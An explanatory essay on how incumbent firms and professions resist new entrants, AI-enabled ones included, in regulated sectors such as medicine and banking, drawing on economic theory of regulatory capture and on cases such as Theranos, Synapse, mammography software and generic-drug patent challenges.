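# Incumbent industry resistance to AI-enabled breakthroughs in regulated sectors

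## Who controls entry to a regulated market, and why incumbents resist

In most markets a new firm can start selling as soon as it has a product, but in medicine, banking and a few other sectors, a series of public and private bodies must approve the product first. This is largely because buyers cannot easily judge for themselves whether a drug is safe or a bank is sound. The rules protect people, but established firms and professions can also use them to resist rivals. A drug company can sue over a patent, and a medical association can lobby for a law that reserves a task to its members. Economists have studied this sort of resistance in settings as different as medieval guilds and generic drugs. It matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems now help to design drugs, read scans and manage money, all in sectors with such rules.

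An *incumbent* is a firm or profession already established in a market, whose income a new product or supplier would reduce. An *entrant* is the firm, product or AI service trying to get in. *Rent* is income above the minimum needed to keep a supplier in the market, often because something keeps rivals out. If a laboratory would run a test for as little as $100 but charges $400 because nobody else may run it, $300 of the price is rent. Patents create rent on purpose, for a fixed term, to pay for research, so rent is not always a sign of abuse. Incumbents may also resist for reasons other than money. A radiologist who opposes a scan-reading program may fear for income, for patients or for both, and an outsider will often struggle to tell which.

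### The five gates

A *gate* is a decision that must go the entrant's way before it can sell. The five kinds are approval, licence, patent clearance, payment, and access to data and infrastructure. A hypothetical small American company can illustrate who makes these decisions. It has used an AI model to find a pattern of blood proteins that reveals pancreatic cancer two years earlier than current methods do, and it wants to sell a test kit with software that reads the result.

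The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that reviews drugs and medical devices, grants approval. In a *safety review*, its staff examine whether the kit and the software are safe and whether they work.

The licence gate applies to people and premises. A laboratory that runs the test needs a federal certificate from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which also runs public insurance for older Americans. State law determines who may order the test and who may explain the result to a patient. The tasks reserved to a licensed profession are its *scope of practice*, and the state boards that enforce it for medicine consist mostly of doctors.

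No one certifies that a product is clear of other companies' patents. If a competitor holds patents on the method of measuring the proteins, that competitor decides whether to sue, and a federal court decides whether the company must stop selling.

CMS and each private insurer then decide whether to cover the test and at what price. A laboratory also needs a billing code for its claims, and the American Medical Association, the country's largest association of doctors, runs the panel that issues most of those codes. In Britain fewer bodies decide on payment, because the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises a single national health service on what is worth buying.

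The last control on entry is access. Hospitals hold the patient records and stored blood samples that the company needs to train and check its model, and the suppliers of hospital record software decide how easily a result can reach the doctor's screen. In finance, the equivalent is customers' account data, which banks hold.

Officials make some of these decisions, and an incumbent can influence those only by persuasion. Persuasion can amount to regulatory capture, in which an industry's actions shift regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. At the patent and access gates, the incumbent may not need to influence anyone, because it decides for itself whether to sue or withhold data. It also needs to stop an entrant at only one of the five gates, and a delay there may be enough. An entrant with an independent 80% chance at each gate would get through all five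 about one time in three.

### What a year of delay is worth

The numbers in this example are invented, but the pattern is typical. A drug earns its maker $1 billion a year in profit. When copies arrive, the maker's annual profit falls to $200 million, and the firm that sells the copy earns $100 million. One more year without copies is therefore worth $800 million to the incumbent and costs the copier $100 million.

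Buyers pay the other $700 million. The industry earned $1 billion before the copy arrived, and the two sellers together earn $300 million afterwards. If the number of pills and the cost of making them stay the same, patients, employers and insurers save the entire difference. Their loss from delay is somewhat larger than that, because some patients who go without the drug at the old price could afford it at the new one. Divided among 100 million people who pay insurance premiums, though, $700 million is $7 each.

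To win that year, the incumbent could sensibly spend up to $800 million and the copier up to $100 million, while someone with only $7 at stake would not hire a lawyer. Even a legal manoeuvre that is unlikely to work can make sense for the incumbent. If it costs $10 million and has a one-in-twenty chance of winning a year's delay, its expected value is $40 million. Competing on price is less attractive because it gives up the income that the incumbent wants to keep. The two firms might also settle. If the incumbent pays the copier between $100 million and $800 million to wait a year, both are better off. This is the reasoning behind the reverse payment, a patent settlement in which the patent holder pays its challenger to enter later.

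### From lost profit to political action

The incumbent in this example fights because it already has a profit to lose. *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) showed that this existing profit also weakens its incentive to invent. If a new method cuts unit cost from c to c′ and raises a monopolist's profit from P to P′, the invention is worth P′ − P to the monopolist. An outside inventor who can charge royalties to a competitive industry has no existing profit to subtract. If the saving is so large that even a monopoly price under the new method would fall below c, the outsider collects all of P′. The outsider's incentive then exceeds the monopolist's by P, the monopolist's original profit.

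Suppose the number of units buyers want is 100 minus the price, so they buy 20 units at a price of 80. With a unit cost of 60, a monopolist maximizes profit by charging 80 and earns 400. If an invention cuts the cost to 10, the best price is 55 and the profit is 2,025. The invention therefore adds 1,625 for the monopolist and 2,025 for the outsider. The outsider also gains more if the cost falls only to 50. The price then cannot exceed 60, the cost of the old method, but a royalty of 10 on 40 units earns the outsider 400, while the monopolist gains 225. Arrow proved that the outsider's incentive is always greater under these assumptions.

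*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, credits the economist Jean Tirole with the term *replacement effect*, which means that part of the monopolist's new profit merely replaces the old. Arrow's monopolist is slow to invent but has no entrant to block, because Arrow assumed that nobody else could enter. The existing profit, P, that makes a monopolist reluctant to invent is also what it would lose if an outsider entered with a much better method, so it can be very willing to obstruct entry.

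Arrow's theorem applies less reliably to new products than to cheaper ways of making old ones. Gilbert explains that a monopolist that can sell both the old product and the new one may earn more from the new one than a newcomer would. A company with the standard treatment for a disease might then prefer to buy an AI-designed successor rather than fight it. Many of the breakthroughs people hope for from AI are new products, so the theorem gives reason to expect resistance in only some of those cases.

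The profit at stake also does not explain why the rules so often favour the side that earns it, since the people who lose $7 each have far more votes. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that a group with a common interest will not necessarily act on it. Each member of a large group benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they helped pay for it, and one person's contribution makes no visible difference. Rational members therefore do not contribute, even when all of them agree on the goal. Small groups often escape this problem because a member with a big enough share of the gain will pay for some lobbying regardless of what the others do.

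Olson relied mostly on counts of which interests had organised. In a federal index of lobbying groups for the late 1940s, 825 of 1,247 organisations represented business. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Consumers, who include the whole population, had no comparable organisations.

Doctors look like an exception because they are numerous and yet formidable lobbyists. Olson argued that the American Medical Association attracted members mainly through benefits they could get only by joining, or more cheaply that way: help against malpractice suits, technical conventions, and a journal that 89% of doctors in a Michigan survey received. Its political power was a by-product of providing these benefits. The same explanation applies to any profession whose association also provides insurance, training or credentials, so the size of a profession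 is a poor guide to how effectively it can lobby.

The contrast between a concentrated incumbent and a dispersed public only partly holds for AI. Several would-be entrants are among the largest companies in the world, and a firm with its own stake has nobody to free-ride on. Olson called such a firm a "group of one". Insurers are also few and large, and a cheaper test saves them money. Olson's argument fits best where the entrant is small and the savings go to people who never see the bill.

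*Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) challenges this line of thought by asking why a group powerful enough to block a new technology wouldn't let it in and take a share of the gains. It also notes that people who stood to lose only money rarely stopped anything important. The Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, failed. The paper proposes that powerful groups block change when it threatens their power, because a group that has lost its power can no longer collect its share, and nobody can credibly promise to pay it afterwards.

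Their model puts a monopolist in charge of the government. Blocking a rival costs it C. It stays in power with probability q if it blocks and with probability s, which is no higher, if it does not. Office brings an income T from taxing citizens, the old monopoly brings a profit Π, and a tax on the more productive rival would bring in R. The monopolist blocks when

(q − s)T + Π − sR > C.

Suppose Π is 1, R is 1.5 and T is 2. If the monopolist is certain to keep power whether or not it blocks the rival, q and s both equal 1 and the left side is −0.5, so the monopolist lets the rival in and taxes it. If the monopolist's chance of keeping power is instead 0.5 after entry and 0.9 after blocking, the left side rises to 1.05, and the monopolist blocks the rival unless blocking costs more than 1.05.

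Acemoglu and Robinson applied this idea to the history of railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and Germany 5,856, against 501 in the Russian empire and 1,357 in the Habsburg lands. Landowners in all four places stood to lose economically from industry. They did not try to stop it in Britain, where the House of Lords protected them, or in Germany, where they allied with industrialists. Elites did try to stop it in Russia and Austria-Hungary, where narrow absolute monarchies had more to fear. Acemoglu and Robinson call their reasons for the difference speculative, and four countries are too few to settle the matter. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002) presents a later model in which threats from abroad can also weaken elites' incentive to block industry. Consistent with this, Russia's rulers changed course after losing the Crimean War.

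They wrote about ruling elites and did not apply the idea to drug companies or medical colleges, but doing so seems useful. In a regulated sector, the closest equivalent to the tax R is a royalty, a supervision fee or a billing code, and the closest equivalent to political power is a seat on the body that sets them. A profession that expects to keep its seat can accept an AI system and earn money from overseeing it, but if it expects to lose the seat, it has no reason to believe promises of compensation.

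The inequality also distinguishes a copy from a breakthrough. In the drug example, the copy reduces the industry's profit from $1 billion to $300 million, so no royalty on the copier could fully compensate the incumbent. A much better product can increase the industry's total profit, in which case a licence fee or a purchase may be worth more to the incumbent than a delay.

### Evidence from two centuries of new technology

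For a long time, most of the evidence on incumbent resistance came from historical episodes, which anyone can pick to suit a theory. Comin and Hobijn (2009), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, were more systematic, using data on the spread of 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries. They had no direct measure of lobbying, and an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2006), describes how they worked around this.

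Comin and Hobijn first sorted technologies by whether an older rival did nearly the same job. The telephone competed with the telegraph, and the steamship with the sailing ship. Bessemer steel had no serious competitor, because the process raised output per hour by a factor of about half a million over the crucible method. Makers of an old technology would gain much from lobbying only if it was a close rival to the new one. They then measured four features of government that should make lobbying easier: a legislature free to act as it chooses, ineffective courts, weak democracy and military rule. A badly governed country may adopt all technologies slowly for reasons unrelated to lobbying. But if lobbying is at work, these features should delay technologies with a close rival more than the others, so Comin and Hobijn estimated that extra delay.

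All four features had the expected extra effect. In the draft, this effect accounts for about half of the variation in how far technologies with a close rival had spread, after removing differences between technologies and periods. The draft also describes how owners of river junks, and officials who profited from shipping rice tribute by canal, opposed railways in China. Opponents blew up bridges, and officials refused permits. China ended the nineteenth century with 829 km of track. Spain, which had comparably autocratic governments for part of the period but almost no navigable rivers, had about 13 times as much.

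The comparison rules out the simplest objection, that poor government slows everything, but it does not show that lobbying is the cause. Buyers have less reason to hurry when the old technology is nearly as good, and if bad government also makes them cautious, for example because credit is scarce, the result would look the same. Some of the statistical results are also fragile. When Comin and Hobijn allowed each country its own fixed gap between the two groups of technologies, the extra effects of democracy and military rule fell by about half and lost statistical significance, though the effect of a legislature free to act survived. The effect of military rule held up better in a second version of the test, which counted only old technologies with high fixed costs and hence few producers. Sorting the technologies also involved judgement; for example, Comin and Hobijn put cars in the group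 with a close rival because early cars were no faster than trains.

In their model, a technology far superior to its predecessor spreads immediately despite lobbying, and every technology spreads eventually. For AI, this implies that lobbying is more likely to delay a test that only slightly improves on the existing one than a cure for an untreatable disease. But the model doesn't include an approval agency. In medicine, even an outstanding drug needs the FDA's permission, and someone can slow it down during the approval process.

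### Why guilds blocked machines, and then could not

Guilds are the longest-running case of incumbent resistance on record. These associations of craftsmen controlled who could practise a trade in much of urban Europe from the Middle Ages, and in some places they lasted well past 1800. Desmet and Parente (2014), in *Resistance to Technology Adoption*, attribute the rise and later collapse of guild resistance to the size of the market.

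Guilds should be most common in mid-sized markets. In a small town, a labour-saving machine would never earn back its fixed cost, so no employer wants it and workers have no need to organise against it. In a mid-sized town, the machine would make a profit, but not enough to cover the cost of defeating the workers, so a guild can keep it out. In a large market, more goods compete, margins shrink, and each firm has to sell more to survive. A bigger firm spreads the cost of the machine over more output, and the profit from adopting it becomes large enough to buy off the workers, move production to the countryside or win over the government.

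Desmet and Parente (2013, discussion paper) tested this on 1,385 Italian guilds in 55 cities between the fourteenth and nineteenth centuries. Until the mid-1700s, cities without guilds averaged around 10,000 people and those with guilds somewhat over 35,000. By 1825, the cities without guilds were larger. Across the whole period, the chance that a city had a guild rose with population up to a point, then fell.

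The pattern is weaker than it looks in a graph. In several of Desmet and Parente's estimates, the downward part of the curve loses statistical significance once they compare cities within the same state or follow the same city over time. Population figures exist for roughly one year per century, and they filled in the rest. A more serious problem is that governments had abolished the guild by law in 90% of the cases where records give a reason for its end. Desmet and Parente reply that governments could not have done so unless the guilds were already weak and industry already strong. That may be right, but a state could also have abolished guilds for its own reasons while its cities happened to be growing.

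If this account of the mechanism is right, wider markets and freer trade could weaken groups that block innovation. *Unleashing growth*, written for general readers in VoxEU, recommended this indirect approach because attacking such groups directly is politically hard. American medicine has moved only partly in that direction. The FDA approves a device for the whole country, but each state writes its own scope-of-practice law, so a company with an autonomous diagnostic system may have to win the same argument in all fifty states, gaining only one state's profits each time.

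Historians also disagree about what guilds were for. Some describe them mainly as a way to train apprentices and vouch for quality that buyers could not judge for themselves, which would make opposition to new machines an occasional side effect. Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, sees them as strong support for the view that institutions arise and survive through political conflict over who gets what. Both accounts can be true of the same workshop, because a seven-year apprenticeship taught the trade and also limited how many people could practise it.

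## Regulatory capture, and how to tell it from honest caution

Many regulatory approval decisions, like guild apprenticeships, can protect the public, incumbents, or both. A regulator who asks an entrant for one more trial may be giving way to incumbents or may sincerely doubt the product, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. Entrants are quick to call a refusal capture, and incumbents readily present their objections as safety concerns, so it helps to know what evidence would distinguish capture from honest caution.

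### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Most economists at the time explained regulation as a remedy for market failures. Stigler also explained why an industry would prefer rules to money. A cash subsidy attracts new firms, who share it until little remains for the old ones, whereas a limit on entry keeps the gains with the existing firms. He therefore predicted that every industry or occupation with enough political power would try to control entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

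Stigler's main test used the limits that every American state had placed on the size and weight of trucks by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. He found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail journey was longer (so that trucks threatened the railways less), and where more of the roads had good surfaces. Together these factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for a truck that served one railway station, but only 7,000 for a truck that served two or more and so competed with the trains, a difference that is hard to explain as road maintenance. But an honest highway engineer would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads, so concern for the public interest may explain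 part of Stigler's results.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers have associated it with the idea ever since.

Sam Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), made the theory less absolute. His politician gains support from an industry as its profit rises and loses support from consumers as the price rises. At the full monopoly price, a small cut costs the industry almost nothing and pleases consumers noticeably, so the politician stops short of giving the industry everything. In Arrow's example, with a unit cost of 60, the monopolist charged 80, and competing firms would charge 60. If the politician counts each dollar of profit in full, and each dollar of benefit to consumers at a weight w, the best price politically is

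(160 − 100w) / (2 − w).

The price is 80 when w is zero, 60 when w is one, and about 73 when w is one half, a price both sides can complain about. In a later essay, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman adds that rules can improve health or safety on balance and still hold back competition. Large drug companies can much more easily afford to prove to the FDA that a drug works than small ones can.

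Stigler thought that researchers should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual effects. But, as the economist Roger Noll observed, every policy makes somebody better off, so a search for winners is almost certain to succeed. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, give an example of how weak the evidence for capture can be. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would in time come round to the railways' view. Scholars have repeatedly quoted the letter as proof that the railways captured their regulator, but it proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected them to.

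Carpenter and Moss define capture as the result or process by which regulation, in law or in application, repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it has to supply three things:

1. an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone else to show it to be wrong;
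2. evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. evidence that the industry acted with this aim, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Suppose established laboratories urge the FDA to demand a 20,000-person trial of the company's blood test for pancreatic cancer. That is lobbying, and it may serve the public as well as the laboratories if they identify a real weakness in the test. The FDA might choose 20,000 because a statistician made a mistake, which would be an error, or because its officials were afraid of missing something, which would be caution, possibly too much of it. It would be capture if 2,000 people were enough to answer the question, the FDA had accepted 2,000 for comparable tests, and the laboratories' campaign caused the change. A competitor's patent suit against the company is not regulatory capture,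 even if the patent is weak.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Suppose a review process prevents $10 billion of harm a year and industry influence over it costs the public $3 billion. They call this *weak capture*, because the influence is worth fighting but abolishing the review would make people worse off. In *strong capture*, the influence does so much harm that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. In the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation suffers from some weak capture and that strong capture is far less common. Industries can also reduce regulation, for example by getting an agency to stop enforcing a rule that costs them money. Carpenter and Moss call this *corrosive capture*, and think that most of the recent public alarm has been about this rather than barriers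 to entry.

Their standard is hard to meet. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes that the editors themselves admit there may be no case that meets it without controversy. Even the closest they could find, the Civil Aeronautics Board, lacks sufficient proof of what the airlines did. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real capture because they consider false accusations the bigger problem at present. That trade-off seems reasonable for a scholar, but it is less comfortable for a legislator who has to vote on a licensing bill next month and will never see the industry's internal emails.

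### Evidence of bias in actual decisions

Some of the best quantitative evidence comes from the prices that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays doctors. The American Medical Association convenes a committee of specialists, known as the RUC, to recommend the relative price of each service. A specialty's society surveys its members about the time and effort a procedure takes, then proposes a value, which two thirds of the committee must approve. Medicare accepts more than 90% of the recommendations.

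Chan and Dickstein (2019), in *Industry Input in Policy Making*, asked whether the committee favours proposals from specialties like its members' own. They counted specialties that perform a similar mix of services, such as hand surgery and orthopaedic surgery, as closely affiliated, because price changes move their incomes together. A one-standard-deviation increase in affiliation between proposers and the committee raised the price by 10%.

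The working paper *Industry Input in Policymaking* (2018) covers 4,423 proposals between 1992 and 2013. To account for the possibility that well-connected specialties simply do more demanding work, it compares proposals within the same meeting and adjusts for which specialties perform each procedure. Most of the remaining variation comes from which eligible societies happened to join a proposal, and it had no relation to the characteristics that predict a procedure's price. If every proposal had the same affiliation, about $1.3 billion a year of Medicare's spending would move from some specialties to others. The winners and losers differ from those critics of the committee usually name. Internal medicine has few seats but benefits from the present arrangement, because surgeons also bill for office visits and so share its interest in the price of those visits. Emergency medicine, whose billing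 codes hardly anyone else uses, would gain 17% in revenue if every proposal had the same affiliation.

The committee's closeness to the proposers may also have some value. Proposals from affiliated specialties came with thinner surveys, but private insurers followed Medicare's price changes more closely when affiliation was high. Chan and Dickstein take this as a sign that specialists tell a friendly committee things that a survey would miss, such as how difficult an operation is. Alternatively, the same specialties may also bargain well with private insurers. For the three-part standard, the study clearly defines the public interest (prices that reflect cost) and measures a shift away from it. Intent is harder to establish, since a committee member may vote for a colleague's proposal out of trust. This looks like weak capture at most, because Medicare would still need to ask somebody how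 hard the work is.

Career prospects may also bias regulators. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked over a million American patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to their future employers, even in comparisons of how the same examiner treated different firms. They also granted more patents to other firms in the future employer's postal district, where they might have looked for a job. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The extra patents seem to have been weaker, since patents that examiners granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations.

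The study gives strong evidence that the prospect of a job affects examiners' decisions, but less support to the idea that incumbents arrange this. Most of the hiring firms are law firms that file applications for inventors, and an entrant can hire the same law firm as an incumbent. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that nothing in their data implies an explicit deal, and they do not recommend a ban on such moves, which might discourage able people from becoming examiners. They also report that earlier studies of bank examiners tended to find no capture. Law firms that defend companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, even preferred to hire its harsher lawyers, so looking tough may help an official get a better job.

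The industry's actions are easier to see in scope-of-practice law because campaign contributions are public. Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who can do much of a family doctor's work, and some states require a doctor to supervise them. McMichael (2017), in *The Demand for Healthcare Regulation*, found that higher political spending by doctors' groups made a state more likely to keep restrictive laws on nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Spending by hospitals, which employ both professions, had the opposite effect. Nurses' own groups had less influence than either. Doctors and hospitals both know a good deal about patient safety, yet each group's spending favored its own financial interests, which suggests that self-interest played a part. Still, donors also give to politicians who already agree with them, so it is hard to know how many votes the money changed.

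These results also don't show which laws are better for patients. Opponents of looser laws warn that nurse practitioners would move into specialist work beyond their training. In *Scope-of-Practice Laws and the Practice Patterns of Nurse Practitioners and Physician Assistants*, McMichael (2025) found little sign of this after states relaxed their laws, apart from some added specialisation in rural areas. That undermines one safety argument, but testing others, such as the risk of missed diagnoses, requires studies of patients' health.

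The history of occupational licensing shows both concern for public safety and incumbents' self-interest. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) traces the licensing of more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. States licensed occupations more often, and earlier, when a worker's mistakes could seriously harm customers. But in nine large occupations, the chance that a state regulated the work also rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association. An influx of immigrant competitors also made regulation more likely. States seldom repealed licensing requirements, and they eventually replaced more than half of their milder rules, such as registration, with full licensing. Licensing can therefore begin as a response to a real danger, then spread or outlast that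 danger because licence holders are organised.

### Caution that looks like capture

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by delaying a good one. The public sees the harm from a bad product much more easily than the harm from a delay. When thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, the victims could be identified. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had refused to approve it in the United States, became a national hero. When someone dies of a disease while a good drug for it is still under review, the death is usually counted as one from that disease, and the family may never learn that the drug existed.

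This difference can distort decisions even if nobody lobbies. Let p be the chance that a product is harmful, H the harm it would do in that case, and B the benefit it would bring otherwise. Approval does more good than harm on average when (1 − p)B is greater than pH, which means when

p < B / (B + H).

Suppose a product has a probability p of causing harm H and otherwise brings a benefit B. If B and H are equal, the regulator should approve it whenever p is below 50%. But if officials count all of the harm and only a tenth of the lost benefit, because hardly anyone will blame them for losing it, they will approve it only if p is below 0.1B / (0.1B + H), or about 9%. They would therefore reject a product with a 20% chance of being harmful, even though it would do a lot of good on average. That decision would help an incumbent with an older product, even if the incumbent had never lobbied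 for it.

Waiting can also be worthwhile because it brings in more evidence. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a regulator that learns about a product over time and must decide when to stop learning and approve it. The regulator responds to political pressure from patients, who are better organised for some diseases than for others. Even though producers have no political influence over it, the regulator favours larger firms and the first firms to treat a disease.

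An invented example shows why the first firm does well. A new drug would save 1,000 people a year from a disease that has no treatment, but there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden side effect that would kill 3,000 people before anyone noticed. Another year of trials would reveal the side effect. Waiting would save 300 lives on average but lose 900 (the 1,000 lives multiplied by the 90% chance that the drug is sound), so the regulator should approve the drug at once. Later, a second firm applies with a drug that would save 1,200 people a year and carries the same 10% risk. Since the first drug already saves 1,000 of them, waiting a year would now lose only 180 lives on average (90% of the other 200) and still save 300, so the regulator should wait. The second firm has the better drug but gets the slower review, and it might well suspect regulatory capture.

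In practice the two explanations are hard to separate. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, a later study that tested such a model on FDA drug reviews, concludes that either capture or consumer pressure can lead regulators to favour early entrants. Faster approvals for established firms are therefore weak evidence of capture. The model also implies that patients can make delay more visible by organising, as AIDS activists did when they besieged the FDA's headquarters in 1988 to demand faster access to experimental drugs.

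### Five questions to ask of an objection

Proving capture to Carpenter and Moss's standard usually takes years and access to documents. The research above suggests some questions that are quicker to answer, and the answers can at least show whether an objection deserves the benefit of the doubt.

1. *Does the rule bind incumbents equally?* If a risk is real, it rarely depends on who arrived first. A demand that only newcomers must meet needs a special reason, for example that the older product has a long safety record. Equal rules can still weigh more heavily on small firms, as Peltzman noted of the FDA's, so a high cost alone means little.

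2. *Can any evidence satisfy it?* Carpenter's cautious regulator is learning, so there is some result that would change its mind. An objector who can name the trial, the sample size and the error rate that would be good enough is in a different position from one who asks for more research each time the research arrives. Some petitions to the FDA against generic drugs are of the latter kind.

3. *Does the decider profit?* The patent examiners show that even a possible future job can affect a decision. The risk is greater when practising members of a profession sit on the board that polices their competitors, as dentists did in the North Carolina case that reached the Supreme Court in 2015.

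4. *Is the cost of delay counted?* A regulator that has estimated how many people will go without treatment, and has decided to wait anyway, has done its job. If the estimate is missing, the likeliest explanation is ordinary fear of blame, though an incumbent can exploit the gap.

5. *Does the objection vanish after a payment?* A fee does not make a scan-reading program more accurate. If a profession calls the program dangerous until its members can bill for supervising it, the objection was at least partly about income. Supervision can make a product safer, however, so it matters whether the supervisors catch any mistakes.

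A bad answer to one of these questions proves little. Someone with a financial interest in an objection may still be right, so the second question probably deserves the most weight because it focuses on the product rather than the objector's character. All five questions also apply when a regulator is enthusiastic about a product, as the history of mammography software shows.

### Three cases where the doubters had a point

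Theranos was a California company that promised to run hundreds of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. It sold tests through Walgreens pharmacies from 2013, at prices well below those of established laboratories, and investors gave it more than $700 million. Scientists who doubted the technology made modest requests, but they were easy to dismiss as defenders of an old industry. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for his work on unreliable research, complained in a medical journal in early 2015 that Theranos had published almost nothing that other scientists could check. The company could have answered by drawing blood from the same patients by finger prick and by the standard method, then publishing the comparison.

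The rules that eventually stopped Theranos look like honest caution on the five questions. CMS requires every clinical laboratory to meet its quality standards, and its inspectors had no stake in a competitor. Delay would have done patients little harm, since they could get the same tests from an ordinary blood draw, if at a higher price. Theranos could also win clearance by presenting evidence, as it did in 2015 when the FDA cleared its test for one type of herpes virus. After an inspection found serious deficiencies, Theranos voided two years of results from its own machines, and CMS revoked its laboratory's certificate in 2016. A jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors in 2022.

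The FDA generally did not review tests that a laboratory designed and ran itself. This exemption was too broad, and it allowed Theranos to sell most of its tests without any prior check of their accuracy. Established laboratories also used the exemption and defended it, so in this case the incumbents' preferred policy made it easier for a bad entrant to get in.

Synapse was a financial technology company that connected banks to consumer apps. Customers of apps such as Yotta believed their money was in an insured bank, and in a sense it was, but the banks relied on Synapse's records to know whose money it was. Bank regulators had been uneasy about such arrangements, and in 2022 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the agency that supervises national banks, warned that they could grow until they caused a severe problem. Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. When its partner banks lost access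 to its systems the following month, more than 100,000 people lost access to about $265 million. The court-appointed trustee, Jelena McWilliams, found that the banks held between $65 million and $96 million less than customers were owed. Federal deposit insurance did not help, because it pays out when a bank fails, and none had.

Established banks have many commercial reasons to disparage fintech companies, so their warnings deserved some suspicion. But it was fair to demand that someone check every day that customers' balances add up to the money in the bank. Any competent firm, new or old, can meet that requirement, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, proposed a rule to this effect in September 2024. Synapse's partner banks, by contrast, had a financial reason to ask too few questions, because the apps brought them deposits. A rule excluding all intermediaries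 would be much harder to justify from this case, because accurate records would have prevented the loss.

In mammography, the interests of the incumbent radiologists and the software makers aligned. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray for the radiologist to look at again. The FDA approved the first system in 1998, and Medicare soon began paying extra for its use. Radiologists still read every image, so the software added a fee without threatening anyone's income. By 2008 they were using it on about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

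Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared results from some 429,000 mammograms at 43 American centres, seven of which adopted the software during the study. At those seven, the share of healthy women who correctly received an all-clear fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 per 1,000 mammograms before adoption to 4.20 after. The study covered an early version of the software, used on film by radiologists who were still getting used to it. Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) largely addressed these limitations with more than 600,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 whether or not they used the software, and those who read some mammograms with it and some without missed more cancers when they used it.

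Evidence could answer the doubts about this product, and it eventually went against the product, but by then insurers had been paying for it for years. The harm was also harder to see than thalidomide's. A woman who has an unnecessary biopsy is usually relieved by the result, and has no way of knowing that the software caused the biopsy. Regulators notice a harmful product when the damage is dramatic, but a useless one can spread without their noticing if the people who decide whether to use it earn a little each time they do.

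The verdict applies to that generation of software. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists using a newer AI system found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, with 44% less reading work and no significant increase in false alarms.

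## Patent thickets and payments to delay generic drugs

Theranos and mammography software both raised doubts about whether they worked. Generic drugs seldom do, because a generic copies a drug that doctors have prescribed for years. Patents are often the reason a generic arrives late. Policymakers intend some of that delay, and the dispute is over how much more delay drug companies obtain by collecting large numbers of patents and paying challengers to wait.

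### How a copy reaches the American market

Until the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a company that wanted to copy a drug had to run its own clinical trials and wait for the patent to expire before applying to the FDA. *The Price Tag of "Pay-for-Delay"* (Feldman, 2022) describes the process that replaced these requirements.

1. *Abbreviated application.* The generic maker shows the FDA that its copy is bioequivalent, meaning that it delivers the same active ingredient to the body at the same rate. For safety and effectiveness it relies on the original company's trials.

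2. *Patent challenge.* The original company lists its patents in an FDA register called the Orange Book (some companies have listed patents that do not belong there). The generic maker can wait for a listed patent to expire, or it can declare the patent invalid or not infringed, which Congressional Research Service (2019) calls a paragraph (iv) certification. The law treats this declaration as an artificial act of infringement, so the two sides can fight in court before anyone has sold a pill.

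3. *30-month stay.* If the patent holder sues promptly, the FDA cannot give final approval until the case ends or 30 months pass, whichever comes first. The patent holder gets this delay by suing, however weak its patent.

4. *180 days of exclusivity.* The first challenger may sell its generic for 180 days before the FDA approves any other challenger's.

The last step deals with the free-rider problem that Olson described. A company that defeats a patent opens the market to every generic maker, so without a reward each would rather let another pay for the lawsuit. The reward can be large. When the generic maker Barr overturned a patent on the antidepressant Prozac, its copy brought in about $368 million in 2002, or 31% of the company's revenue. After the 180 days, this income falls quickly. A 2019 FDA analysis found that manufacturers' prices fall by 39% with one generic on the market and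 by more than 95% with six.

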